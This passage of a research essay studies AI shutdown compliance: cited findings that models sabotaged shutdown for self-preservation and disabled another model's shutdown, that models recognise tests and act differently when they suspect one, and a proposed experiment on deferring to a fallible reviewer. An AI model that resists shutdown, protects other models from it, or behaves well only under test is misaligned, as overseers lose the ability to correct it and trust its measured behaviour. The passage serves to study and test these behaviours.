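Other researchers disagree about how much the wording of the task matters. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song's team tested whether models protect one another, and she told the magazine that the team's prompts had contained no such language. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown of another model with which it had a friendly history in 99.7 per cent of trials. The two studies tested different behaviour, so both results may be right, but a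 low rate in one kind of test is a poor guide to the rate in another.

### Models that notice the test

A test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest.

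These scores show what models can do when asked directly. A model may not think about the matter unprompted, and the public transcripts may differ from a company's real traffic. But models sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Their post for OpenAI describes how o3 and later models came to reason more about grading and oversight during training meant to improve their abilities.

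Looking for such remarks is not enough, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of the outputs from each of six open-weight models. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but acknowledge that they cannot tell how much awareness went unexpressed.

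Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and mistakes one real task in ten for a test. It always stops when it classifies a situation as a test, and otherwise stops half the time. It would fail to stop in 5 per cent of tests but 45 per cent of real tasks. Such a model influences how its overseer expects it to behave, although training could produce this behaviour without any intent to mislead.

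A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply at once. When it had been told to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the remaining failures. A model that treats the switch as a puzzle may resist in the test and comply in real use, so an overseer can't correct for awareness simply by assuming that the true rate of resistance is higher than the measured one.

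Realistic material makes shutdown tests look less like tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged more than 0.9 for the benchmark tasks, even before the request to stop. For the SWE-chat sessions, they averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the shutdown exchange itself looked suspicious. However, estimates for real conversations in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests were no more suspicious than ordinary use. These estimates don't establish whether the tested models themselves detected a test.

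### What compliance leaves open

Thorstad sets two separate requirements for an agent, that it shut down when asked and that it not try to prevent the request. ShutdownMod tests only the first, and notes that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. It also tests only goals given to the models as instructions, and a model that had acquired a goal of its own in training might resist more.

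Even perfect compliance would not show why a model complied. The model might treat the overseer's request as evidence that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or it might stop because training had taught it to obey. These two models would behave differently if the overseer became less reliable, but none of the tests above varied her reliability.

In all three ShutdownMod collections, models failed least often when told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes. They seem to have taken into account that more work would have little value, but the six requests also differed in other ways. Without the signature check, models complied best with the emergency halt, which didn't mention the value of the work.

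The tests also provide little evidence about private information. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent when the request came early to 1.2 per cent when it came late, and in more of the later failures the model mentioned that the work was nearly done. The model may have known this when its overseer did not. But on Terminal-Bench failures were least common at the end, and none of the tests varied what the overseer knew.

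These results also do not establish that a model maximises expected value. The effect of usefulness in *Instrumental Choices* is consistent with that, but the lack of any effect from higher stakes is harder to interpret, because "critical" has no numerical value and higher stakes might make both success and obedience more important. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) set a clearer trade-off. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, which the prompt rates from 0 to 10. A model that consistently valued points and disliked shutdown should choose 3 up to some length of shutdown and 2 beyond it. Switching back and forth as the shutdown grew longer would be hard to reconcile with stable values.

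### An experiment on deferring

A direct test would vary the overseer's accuracy and the model's private information separately. Suppose a model manages a company's servers and considers a change that will either save £10,000 or cost £20,000. The model can make the change, submit it to a reviewer that may block it, or drop it. Only the model can read a diagnostic report that shows how likely the change is to save money. The reviewer is a program, so the experimenters can keep its accuracy the same whatever the report shows.

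The accuracy threshold for a fallible overseer then predicts what an agent that shared the company's interests would do:

| Model's confidence in the change | Reviewer right 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Drop | Submit | Submit | Submit |
| 70% | Submit | Submit | Submit | Submit |
| 90% | Make | Make | Submit | Submit |
| 99% | Make | Make | Make | Submit |

A model that had learned always to ask would submit the change in every case. One that optimized only for completing changes would always make them without asking. One whose choices depended on its own confidence but not on the reviewer's accuracy would choose differently across rows but not across columns. Real models choose partly at random, so researchers would look for a rise in submissions around each threshold. With 100 runs for each of the 16 combinations, they could estimate each rate to within about 10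 percentage points.

Two additions would test the model's reasoning more closely:

- The reviewer could be right about 90 per cent of database changes and 60 per cent of network changes. At a confidence of 90 per cent, a model that knows which kind it has should submit the first and make the second without asking. If the two kinds are equally common and it cannot tell them apart, her average accuracy is 75 per cent and it should submit neither. This would show whether private information changes its choice.
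- One reviewer could approve everything, while another is right 85 per cent of the time about good and bad changes alike. At a confidence of 90 per cent, the first is right more often, but her verdict contains no information. If each review costs £200, the model should submit to the second reviewer and not to the first. A model that prefers the first is counting correct verdicts and not weighing what they tell it.

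A model that maximises expected money should make the same choices if the experimenters multiply all the sums of money by ten. In half of the runs, the experimenters could also tell the model that a veto would end its session and that an equally good system would take over. The replacement would not affect the company, so a model that submitted fewer changes in those runs would show some preference for keeping itself running.

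The dispute over the maths test shows that the instructions need careful wording. The company should state clearly that the model may decide whether to ask. A second version of the instructions should require the model to ask every time, to test whether it still obeys when the threshold favours acting alone.

The thresholds also depend on the model's own probability estimates, which may differ from the probabilities the experimenters intended. In separate runs, the experimenters could ask the model how likely the change is to succeed and how often the reviewer is right, then recalculate the predictions from its answers. Stating all the probabilities in the prompt would be simpler, but it would make the scenario look like an exam question. Conveying them through past reviews and diagnostic reports among the working files would look more natural, though the model might then misjudge them.
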